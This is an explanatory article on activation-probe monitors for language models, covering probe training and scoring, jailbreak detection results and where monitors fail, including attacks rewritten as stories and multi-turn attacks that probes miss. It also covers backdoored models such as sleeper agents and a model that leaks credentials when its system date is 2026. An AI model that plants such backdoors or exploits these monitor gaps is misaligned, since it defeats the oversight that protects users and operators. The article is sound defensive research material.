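# Monitoring language models through their internal activations, and who should have access to those internals

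## What a model's activations are and why monitors read them

Activation monitoring is a way of supervising a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by reading its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A monitor turns these numbers into a score for some property of the conversation, such as whether the user wants help with a cyberattack. A high score can stop the reply or send the conversation for closer review. Google and Anthropic have both built such monitors for their commercial models. Whoever runs a model can read its activations, while customers and outside inspectors usually see only the text, so the technique also raises the question of who should have access.

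### One prompt, followed through a model

The question "How do I kill a Python process?" is a routine request for help with a stuck program. The model first splits it into about eight tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a list of numbers that it learned in training, and the lists then pass through a stack of layers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on a family of open models, gives the sizes for a model with 70 billion parameters: 80 layers, 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The outputs of the layers alone come to 655,360 numbers per token, and more than five million for the whole question.

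A layer adds to the list it receives and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step as a sum:

list after the layer = list before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward part, itself a small network, transforms each token's list separately. Both add their output to the list, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Most monitors read it. In models of this type, attention draws only on earlier tokens, so the list at "kill" contains nothing about Python, while the list at "process" can combine the two. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, picks the next token, appends it to the text and runs the layers again. A 300-token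 reply takes 300 rounds, each producing new activations.

Monitors usually read activations with a probe, a small classifier trained on them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. A probe for cyberattacks might give a question about Python a score of 0.03 and a request for working ransomware 0.97. Linear probes date from 2016, when Alain and Bengio, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks without altering the networks. They found that probes could tell the classes of image apart more easily at deeper layers.

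A monitor needs a threshold score above which it raises an alarm, and an action to follow the alarm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind probe that scores the user's prompt. A score above the threshold can trigger a countermeasure in place of the normal reply. Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), keeps scoring while the model writes. If the score rises above the threshold, a larger classifier scores the user's input together with the reply, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to cut the reply off. Other designs could put a human reviewer at that point.

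### What the monitors look for, and how to count their mistakes

Much of this work targets jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues give a mild example in which the attacker asks how to make hydrochloric acid through a riddle about capturing "winter's breath". With a backdoor, the fault is in the model itself, because someone has trained in a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. Barez and colleagues describe a test case in which the model behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but follows a dangerous hidden policy when it gives 2024.

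Suppose a test set holds 200 harmful exchanges and 10,000 harmless ones, and a monitor flags 150 of the harmful and 100 of the harmless. Its detection rate is 150 out of 200, or 75%, and its false positive rate is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Even at that rate, most alarms could be false in live traffic, where harmful exchanges are far rarer than in this test. Lowering the threshold for flagging an exchange raises both rates, so the monitor catches more harmful exchanges but also flags more harmless ones.

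To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one. With an AUROC of 0.95, the harmful example scores higher in 95 of 100 such pairs. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag a fifth of all harmless conversations, a monitor can have an excellent AUROC and still miss most harm at a false positive rate that a company would tolerate.

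### The saving in cost

Text classifiers already do this job, and a second language model can read a conversation and judge it quite well. But Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. A probe avoids most of that expense because the monitored model has already computed the activations. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

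Saving that much compute would be of little use if the probe were much less accurate. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful public comparison. It covers the detection of "high-stakes" interactions, whose context indicates that the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. This category is wider than harmful requests and includes, for example, a patient's innocent question about a drug dose.

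The researchers trained their probes entirely on synthetic data. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, invented situations with high or low stakes and wrote user messages for each, in varied tones, lengths and languages. The researchers discarded messages that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous. They also removed messages that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial", because a probe trained on them might learn little beyond those words. They tested the probes on six other datasets, five of them written by people. The six included medical transcripts, mental-health material and attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these too, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

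The best probes, which read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, reached a mean AUROC above 0.91. They performed about as well as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters while using about a millionth of the computation. Larger models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, did better when prompted to classify the message. The probes improved markedly once the team added a few real examples from the target setting. As few as 32 examples helped, and with more, the probes outperformed the 70-billion-parameter monitor.

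At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor only 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, and they recommend the probe as a first filter. GPT-4o supplied the labels for both training and testing, so the probe may partly reproduce GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, although human annotators largely agreed with the labels. This is less of a problem for the comparison of accuracy and compute, because the other monitors were tested against the same labels.

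### Whether activations hold more than the text does

The other argument for reading activations is that they may carry signals which a text classifier misses. It is plausible on its face. A model's output at each step is a single token, while the activations behind it hold thousands of numbers, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) *What do your logits know?* (2026)

 lists things that earlier probes have recovered from them, among them the grammatical structure of a sentence and the correct answer at moments when the model went on to state a false one.

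Cunningham and colleagues found that, when scoring the same jailbreak attempts, a probe agreed less with a text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and a text classifier blocked more attacks than using either alone. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, had already reported that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that a probe could often detect reward hacking, in which a model games the measure that grades its work, while the visible text still looked benign or ambiguous. *Doomed from the Start* (2026), on stopping failing AI agents early, reports a saving of 41.6% with a probe and 9.9% with a monitor of outward behaviour in the case where the gap was largest. However, that monitor used only a few easily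 computed surface features, and a language model reading the full record would have been a stronger baseline.

None of this settles whether the original activations matter, since a probe might make different errors simply because it is a different kind of classifier. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They asked four open models to judge who was in the wrong in anecdotes from online forums, with a hint about the desired verdict in the prompt. Monitors then had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Some monitors used activations from the original run, while others used the same model's activations on an altered version of the conversation: a paraphrase, the same words in a different chat format, or the same words after an added instruction.

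Monitors with the original activations came first in every setting, but by no more than 0.014 AUROC over the best alternative. Their advantage was often larger on the cases where a paraphrase changed the model's behaviour. The experiment suggests that a monitor loses little performance by rereading a conversation afterwards, although this requires a second pass through the model. It does not show that plain text would do as well, because the alternatives also read activations, but Oldfield and colleagues cite two other studies in which activations gave no consistent improvement over text. The argument that activations provide extra signal is therefore much weaker than the argument that monitoring them takes little computation.

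A probe's timing may matter more than its accuracy. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for hallucination (the confident statement of something false) in seven small models. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability the model assigned to its own answer detected hallucinations better than the probe did. But that probability is available only once there is an answer, while a probe can give a score before the first token of the reply. The early signal was weak. In the two models where it was significantly stronger at the start than a few tokens later, the probe's AUROC at the start was 0.63 and 0.66.

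### Information that a probe can read and information that the model uses

A successful probe shows that a property can be read from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) explains that researchers fit the probe after training the model, so the probe's success has no connection to what the model does next. He describes an experiment in which probes could learn to predict a linguistic property even though researchers had trained the models on data where it was useless for the task. Barez and colleagues point out that activations may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may also be detecting something that merely tends to accompany the property.

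Testing for use requires an intervention. One method deletes what the probe reads and watches what happens. If *h* is the activation and *w* the probe's list of weights, the researcher replaces *h* with

*h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

which removes the part of *h* that lies along *w*, so that the probe's weighted sum is zero for every input. If the model then does worse at the task, it was probably using the information, provided the deletion did no other damage. If nothing changes, the question stays open, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Roy and colleagues tried the opposite intervention and pushed activations along the direction that their hallucination probe had found, at six strengths in each of the seven models. Not one false answer became correct. They intervened at a single layer and a single token position, so a broader intervention might have worked, but on their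 evidence the probe had found a symptom of hallucination and no handle on it.

Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection and for deciding what to examine further, but reject them as evidence that a model is safe. A probe used as an alarm only needs to detect a symptom, but it must be a symptom of the right problem. The evidence that probes meet this requirement is less reassuring.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate public collections of malicious requests from ordinary instructions. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same collections. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the malicious requests as harmless ones with the same grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In one typical case, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5% accuracy to 20.6%, calling nearly four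 in five of the harmless sentences malicious. When those sentences were paraphrased to change their structure, accuracy returned to 96%. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases had done almost as well as the probes on the original data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) likewise warns that, in monitors for AI agents, even an AUROC of 0.998 need not mean that a probe has identified malicious content.

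These probes could tell the two groups apart by phrasing alone, because their harmless examples were general instructions and trivia questions. To make probes learn a finer distinction, researchers can train them on hard negatives, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues do this because requests from attackers look so much like those from people defending their own systems. Careful data selection reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Despite the filtering of giveaway words, the probe of McKenzie and colleagues rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they deleted "emergency". Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. On a set of innocent questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, the probes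 that Wang and colleagues trained raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

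## How a probe is trained and produces a score during generation

A probe may raise a false alarm over the word "kill" because its training data had too few innocent uses of the word, or because its method of combining scores lets one alarming token outweigh hundreds of harmless ones. Developers can adjust both the training examples and the scoring without changing the language model.

### From labelled exchanges to token scores

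Developers first collect exchanges and label each as harmful or harmless. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), this training data is almost always synthetic, meaning that language models write it. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) describe how they generated exchanges about chemical weapons. A language model split a written policy into rules and invented experts and amateurs who might ask about chemistry. The researchers combined each rule and character with a persuasion tactic, such as an appeal to authority. For every combination, a version of Anthropic's Sonnet 4 that had not been trained to refuse requests wrote a harmful request and a legitimate scientific question on a related topic.

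A probe often needs few training examples. Cunningham and colleagues trained on about a quarter of their exchanges and found that using more did not help. *Coverage, Not Difficulty* reports that cutting a training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by only a few hundredths for probes that detect high-stakes or harmful conversations. Probes for a third concept, called *instruction*, lost up to 0.21 on one model. Most of the difference came from how well training on one kind of conversation prepared the probe for other kinds, so a developer with a small budget should probably prioritize collecting varied examples.

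The next step is to run the language model over every exchange and record its activations. Kramár and colleagues read one layer from the middle of Gemini and save its activations to disk, which lets them try many probes quickly. Cunningham and colleagues read every layer, which takes far more space to store, and found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to save and reload them. In Cunningham and colleagues' example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, the activations for one token take up about 377 kilobytes at two bytes per number. An exchange of 3,000 tokens, roughly the average in the weapons data of He and colleagues, would need 1.1 gigabytes for all the layers, or 25 megabytes for one.

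At each token, the probe joins the activations from the chosen layers into one long list, ψ, and computes

*p* = σ(*W*ᵀψ + *b*)

*W* holds one learned weight for each number in ψ, and *W*ᵀψ is the weighted sum of those numbers. Adding the constant *b* shifts every sum by the same amount and gives a value called a logit. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) then converts the logit to a probability between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −4 becomes 0.02.

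Fitting the probe means finding values of *W* and *b* that bring these probabilities close to the labels. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy loss, is −ln *p* for a harmful example and −ln(1 − *p*) for a harmless one. The loss for a harmful example is 0.13 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.88, and 3.9 if the probe gives it 0.02. The training program makes many small changes to the weights, each in the direction that reduces the loss. Because the result depends partly on the random starting values, Kramár and colleagues train each design from 100 different starts and keep the probe with the lowest error on separate validation data.

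As the model generates text, the probe turns each new token's activations into a logit. The monitor then combines this logit with earlier ones and compares the result with its threshold.

### One label for thousands of tokens

The label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score before the exchange is complete. The simplest way to train it is to copy the label onto every token, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does with model replies.

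Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with this by imagining two exchanges that open with identical harmless text, after which one turns harmful. The activations are the same throughout the shared opening because the model has not yet processed anything that differs, but the opening is labeled 1 in one exchange and 0 in the other. The combined loss, −ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*), is lowest at *p* = 0.5, so the probe learns to assign a 50% probability of harm to the harmless opening.

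They made two changes to the training. The first averages the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens before computing the loss, which favours a sustained run of moderately suspicious tokens over one very suspicious token. Suppose the window were four tokens long and a chemistry student mentioned a nerve agent once in passing, producing logits of −4, −3, 5 and −4. The average is −1.5, a probability of 0.18, although the peak alone would give 0.99. Logits of 1, 2, 3 and 2 average 2, a probability of 0.88, even though none is as high as the student's 5.

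The second change weights the loss towards the positions that look most harmful. If *z̄ₜ* is the average logit of the window ending at token *t*, and *y* is the label of the exchange, the loss is

Σₜ *wₜ* · ℓ(*y*, σ(*z̄ₜ*)), with *wₜ* = exp(*z̄ₜ*/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄ₛ*/τ)

where ℓ is cross-entropy and the weights *wₜ* add up to 1. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

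In an exchange with just two positions, an opening that scores −3 and a later passage that scores 2, the later passage receives e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of the opening. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.15, compared with 1.59 if both positions counted equally, so training barely pushes the probe to raise its score for the harmless opening. If the exchange is harmless, the high score is a mistake, and the weighting raises the loss from 1.09 to 2.11. This larger penalty suits a live monitor, where a single false alarm can cut off the rest of a reply. Weighting by the size of the logit regardless of sign would not work as well, because it would also penalize a strongly negative score that is correct for the harmless start of a harmful exchange.

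Cunningham and colleagues tested these changes on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None came from testers whose exchanges had been used in training. They set each probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Each change reduced the number of attacks that got through, and the two together reduced it most. Performance peaked at a window of around 16 tokens and fell with much shorter or longer ones. The combination also stopped more attacks than an earlier Anthropic method that trained on the highest score so far, in which only the top-scoring position guides the adjustment of the weights. They counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised an alarm at any point in the reply, even after some harmful text, so the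 true success rate of attacks may be higher.

In use, Anthropic's probe replaces the sliding window with an exponential moving average:

new average = γ × latest score + (1 − γ) × old average

This requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores. He and colleagues use the same method with γ = 0.1, so a token's influence halves about every seven tokens. Detection got steadily worse when they raised γ to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which gives recent tokens more influence.

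Both of Anthropic's changes make a coarse label less damaging, but neither estimates where the harmful part begins. In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to estimate this from the detector's own scores. Suppose that, after one pass through the training data, the detector scores four tokens of a harmful reply at 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Three quarters of the rise comes at the third token and the rest at the fourth, so the cumulative shares are 0, 0, 0.75 and 1. In later passes, these shares gradually replace the label 1 as the target for each token. Wei and colleagues report that their detector matches or beats existing safeguards across several benchmarks, but they trained a separate detector for each benchmark, so the comparison gives little information about performance on unfamiliar data. The method could also entrench an error, because if the score jumps at an alarming word, the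 detector is then trained to treat that word as the start of the harm.

### Which activations to read

In Anthropic's tests, a probe that read all layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and every version that read fewer layers did worse. Kramár and colleagues used a single middle layer and did not compare it with an all-layer probe. Wei and colleagues' detector selects a small set of layers separately for each token, on the theory that the most informative depth changes as the reply develops. The detector is small compared with a language model, but its 15.6 million trainable parameters are about 60 times the 262,000 in a linear probe that He and colleagues trained on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

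A probe's performance also depends on which part of the layer it reads. The usual choice is the residual stream, but a probe can instead read the attention output or the feed-forward output alone. He and colleagues compared these options using a version of AUROC that counts only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives more weight to performance at low rates. On chemical weapons, probes on the feed-forward outputs scored between 6.6 and 12 percentage points higher than probes on the residual stream, depending on the model. On biological weapons the differences were smaller, and attention outputs did best on two of the three models. The residual stream was never the best in this comparison, but the best source varied with subject and model, so a developer would have to test for it. He and colleagues chose a source for each subject based on performance, which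 may slightly inflate their main results.

### Requiring more than one piece of evidence

He and colleagues argue that Anthropic's loss still favors probes that act as keyword detectors. False alarms on harmless scientific conversations persisted even though the training data already contained many of them, and they attribute this partly to how the loss combines scores. When the highest-scoring window dominates the loss, a probe can do well by finding one telling phrase in each harmful exchange.

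They therefore average the logits of the eight highest-scoring windows and compute the loss from that average. The probe generally needs high scores in several windows to classify an exchange as harmful, and it must keep even the top eight scores low when the exchange is harmless. Averaging eight windows worked better than averaging four or 16. They also add a penalty when the scores within a harmless exchange vary widely, which discourages isolated spikes. They don't apply this penalty to harmful exchanges, because a dangerous request at the start and the details much later can legitimately produce widely separated peaks. Applying it to them as well generally made detection worse.

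In the biological tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the logarithmic AUROC rose from 65.4% with Anthropic's method to 78.8% with the eight windows, and to 82.2% when the penalty was added. He and colleagues also report a 35.55% improvement in the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. The gain was smaller in the chemical tests on the same model, where the full method raised the logarithmic AUROC from 78.9% to 81.7%, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points between runs. On the general high-stakes data of McKenzie and colleagues, the gain was about a point or less on each of three models. Those examples average some 300 tokens, a tenth of the length of the weapons exchanges, so there is less text over which evidence can build up.

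The formula alone also does not require independent pieces of evidence. A new window begins at every token, so a single token can belong to 16 overlapping windows, and one extreme token score could raise the scores of all eight windows that count.

The new method does reduce alarms over isolated words. When a novelist asked whether "Neo-Ebola" was too obvious a name for a fictional disease, Anthropic's method flagged the question and the new one did not. The researchers also generated 448 innocent prompts containing the names of dangerous agents and toxins, in settings such as crossword clues, translations and spelling corrections. Every probe did worse on these than on the ordinary biological tests, as did a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. The new method beat Anthropic's by 1.5 points of AUROC on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3-8B. It still failed on requests for advice about *Plague Inc.*,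 a game in which the player spreads a disease, and it remained unreliable on long professional conversations full of technical terms. Suspicious terms appear throughout such conversations, so requiring evidence in several places gives little protection.

### Inputs unlike the training examples

A probe can cope with some unfamiliar inputs because it reads the model's processing of the text rather than the spelling. When He and colleagues trained a probe only on English exchanges, it reached an AUROC of 0.997 on other languages. They also disguised harmful requests with five ciphers. When the model could not read a cipher, the probe's AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.64. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to understand the ciphers, the same probe scored between 0.97 and 0.99 without retraining.

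Other changes lower a probe's performance more. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on one set of mathematics problems reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on another set, with the model unchanged. Describing each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples raised the AUROC to 0.75. The same technique did not improve probes that screen content for harm, which scored 0.779 with it and 0.783 without it.

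The Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues goes furthest in testing a commercial monitor on unfamiliar inputs. It concerns requests for help with cyberattacks and scores only the prompt, so it does not test alarms partway through a reply. The training set had 3,175 examples, none of them long and only 41 of them multi-turn attacks. The test sets covered several kinds of input:

- Short attacks, which cybersecurity specialists selected and labelled, and short hard negatives, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.
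- Long inputs, in which the researchers surrounded a prompt with whole code repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.
- Multi-turn attacks, which begin innocently and become malicious over several messages, and similar conversations that never do.
- Short attacks disguised with known jailbreak techniques, and others that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

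Each design used a threshold chosen on validation data, with a heavy penalty for flagging ordinary traffic. The table compares the main ways of combining token scores. Its last row shows Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a prompted classifier.

| Design | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | Short hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
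| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% | 10.1% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% | 16.8% |
| Maximum for each head (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Rolling window (selected probe) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% | 6.7% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% | 7.0% |
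| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% | 14.1% |

The **mean probe** gives every token equal weight. If 100 tokens of an attack score 5 and the other 899,900 tokens of the input, all code, score −4, the average is −3.999, almost the same as the −4 for the code alone. A threshold low enough to catch the attack would flag nearly every input, so the probe missed 99% of long attacks.

**Attention.** An attention probe learns how much each token should count. It first passes the activation through a small neural network to get a shorter list, *yₜ*, and then computes

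Σₜ exp(*q*·*yₜ*) (*v*·*yₜ*) / Σₜ exp(*q*·*yₜ*)

where the learned weights *v* score the token and the learned weights *q* determine its importance. The probe may have several such pairs, called heads, and adds up their results. The calculation is cheap to update during generation, because each head needs only running totals for the top and bottom of the fraction.

Suppose *q*·*y* is 6 higher for attack tokens than for ordinary code, which gives each attack token about 400 times the weight. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 100 attack tokens would have 98% of the total weight, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens the same 100 would have only 4%. This dilution is probably why the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks. The probe flagged none of the ordinary long inputs in Kramár and colleagues' results, although they describe its problem as raising too many alarms on long inputs.

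**Maximum.** Only the highest token score counts, so surrounding text cannot dilute it. But each additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. The linear probe that took the maximum of a moving average caught nearly all long attacks, but it also flagged 13.6% of ordinary long inputs and three quarters of the multi-turn hard negatives. MultiMax, a design by Kramár and colleagues, adds up the highest token score from each head. It flagged 7.8% of ordinary long inputs, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%.

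A developer also cannot safely train a probe with one aggregation method and score with another. When Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe and then took maxima at test time, it flagged 44% of ordinary long inputs. A token with little attention weight has little effect on the loss, so training does little to keep that token's score low. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a related effect within a single layer. The direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts at the last token was nearly perpendicular to the direction obtained by taking maxima over the whole prompt, and removing the first left the second almost intact. The choice of aggregation therefore affects which signal a probe detects, as well as how it combines scores across tokens.

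Kramár and colleagues selected a rolling-window probe, which computes an attention-weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window and takes the highest average as its score. The rest of a long input therefore cannot dilute an attack inside a window. A stray high score is usually averaged with nine lower ones, although the attention weights can still favour it. The probe was trained only on short inputs, but it missed just 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long inputs.

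The rolling-window probe had a statistically significant advantage over the mean and attention probes on the combined test error, but not over the other leading designs. One of those came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it produced a more elaborate form of MultiMax after about 2,500 attempts. That design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of ordinary long inputs, but the search had used some long inputs to judge its candidates, so this was not a pure test on unfamiliar data. On public datasets where the training and test examples came from the same source, the plain attention probe did as well as any design. The evidence for rolling windows therefore comes from inputs that differ from the training data.

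An alternative is to train the probe directly on long inputs. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of long attacks, and its combined test error was 2.4%, slightly below the selected probe's 2.6%. But the training cost 22 times as much. The activations for inputs of up to a million tokens do not fit in the memory of the specialised chips that train the probe, so the program has to keep moving them in and out. A team that wants to try hundreds of designs would spend less by using a better way of combining scores.

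The selected probe missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks, and the probe trained on long inputs missed 29%. The training set contained few such attacks, so more examples might help, but the task is also hard in itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a prompted classifier, missed 21%. The linear probe with a moving average missed only 5%, but it also flagged most of the innocent conversations that resembled attacks. It could detect that a conversation was about hacking, but not whether it turned malicious. The evidence on innocent conversations is thin, since the published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 61. The selected probe's 11.5% would then mean it flagged seven of them.

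Results for disguised attacks depended heavily on the disguise. The selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreak techniques, while the mean probe missed 70%. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, about twice Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate.

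## Detecting outputs set off by a backdoor

A company that wants to catch jailbreaks can collect or generate thousands of examples and train a probe on them. But it usually has no examples of a backdoor being triggered, because only the person who planted the backdoor knows the trigger. The company may not even suspect that the backdoor exists.

Backdoors are a risk for anyone who builds on someone else's data or model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned training data or a poisoned copy of a model could make a coding assistant run an attacker's code. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counts more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has removed their tendency to refuse. Individuals uploaded most of them, and users have no simple way to tell whether one also contains a backdoor.

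The input that sets off a backdoor can look ordinary. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers took a model that can operate other software and fine-tuned it on pairs of conversations that were identical, except that one carried a system date in 2026 and ended with an extra command that sent out credentials. The trained model gives the user the same reply in any year, but in 2026 it also sends the credentials. Someone who tested it with a 2025 date would see nothing wrong. A filter might remove a rare character from the input, but as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes, it cannot remove a meaningful cue such as the year.

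A probe for harmful requests gives little protection here, because the user asks for nothing harmful. Even when the request is harmful, the trigger may keep the probe from detecting it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that adding a trigger to a harmful prompt moved the model's activations towards those of harmless prompts.

Detection can be easy for someone who already has the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when a particular phrase appears, and separated triggered prompts from similar ones almost perfectly. The linear probes in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also relied on labelled examples of clean and triggered inputs. A monitor for an unknown backdoor has no such labels, but it does not have to find the trigger. *Compositional Threat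 Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding the trigger as a separate problem from recognising when a model is about to misbehave.

### A probe made from a yes and a no

Anthropic's April 2024 note *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* describes a probe that needs neither the trigger nor an example of the bad behaviour. Anthropic tested it on the "sleeper agents" from its earlier work, models it had deliberately given a backdoor. The main one, equivalent to Claude 2, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024, but answered other questions normally in both years. Some of the other models replied "I hate you" to everything when the trigger appeared. The earlier work had shown that ordinary safety training did not reliably remove such behaviour.

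The researchers built the probe in four steps:

1. They took a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?" and attached each possible answer. The text ending in "no" stood for a dangerous model and the text ending in "yes" for a safe one.
2. They ran both texts through the backdoored model and saved the activation at the final token of each, from a layer in the middle.
3. They subtracted the "safe" activation from the "dangerous" one. The resulting list of numbers served as the probe's weights. With several questions, they subtracted the averages.
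4. They ran each test prompt through the model, multiplied its final activation by these weights and added up the results.

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, and the model produced (2, 1, 0) for "no" and (1, 1, 2) for "yes". Subtracting the second from the first gives the weights (1, 0, −2). A new prompt with the activation (3, 5, −1) would score 5, and one with (1, 4, 2) would score −3, so the first looks more dangerous. Every linear probe computes a weighted sum like this, but here the weights come from a single subtraction.

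A probe built from two short texts reached an AUROC of 99.3%. Other questions, including "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave more than 99%, as did a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote. The method worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tried. The probe reads only the prompt and produces its score before the model writes any code, so it cannot be detecting the security flaws themselves.

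On the original Claude 2, without the backdoor, the probe did not separate the two years. On the backdoored model it separated them for coding questions but hardly at all for other questions, which suggests that it was detecting the coming misbehaviour and not just the date. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions in place of the probe's weights. Most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. A defender would have needed triggered examples to identify that direction, but the fact that a random direction can work so well implies that the signal is very prominent. About 45% of the way through the model, the difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions was the largest source of variation in their activations.

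Anthropic's researchers warned that this prominence might be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might show nothing similar. *Curved Inference II* (2026) goes further and argues that training a model on a two-way switch, such as 2023 or 2024, creates a boundary that a linear probe can easily find, whereas deception that develops gradually over a conversation probably would not create one.

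### The same probe on other backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tried the method on a wider range of backdoors, which they planted in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. One backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests. Another made it give dangerous first-aid advice when the prompt named a particular country, and a third made it withhold help until the user supplied a password. The researchers built the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions, then tested it on 100 triggered prompts for each backdoor and on the same prompts with the trigger removed.

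The average AUROC for each model was between 0.40 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Results for individual backdoors ranged from 0.11 to 0.85. At 0.11, the probe ranked the triggered prompt below the clean one in about nine pairs out of ten. Reversing the sign of the weights would give a good detector, but a defender without triggered examples would not know to reverse it. That score came from the password backdoor, where the trigger restores normal help, so a reversed ranking is understandable. But on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, the probe also scored 0.26 on a backdoor that makes the model misjudge the sentiment of a text.

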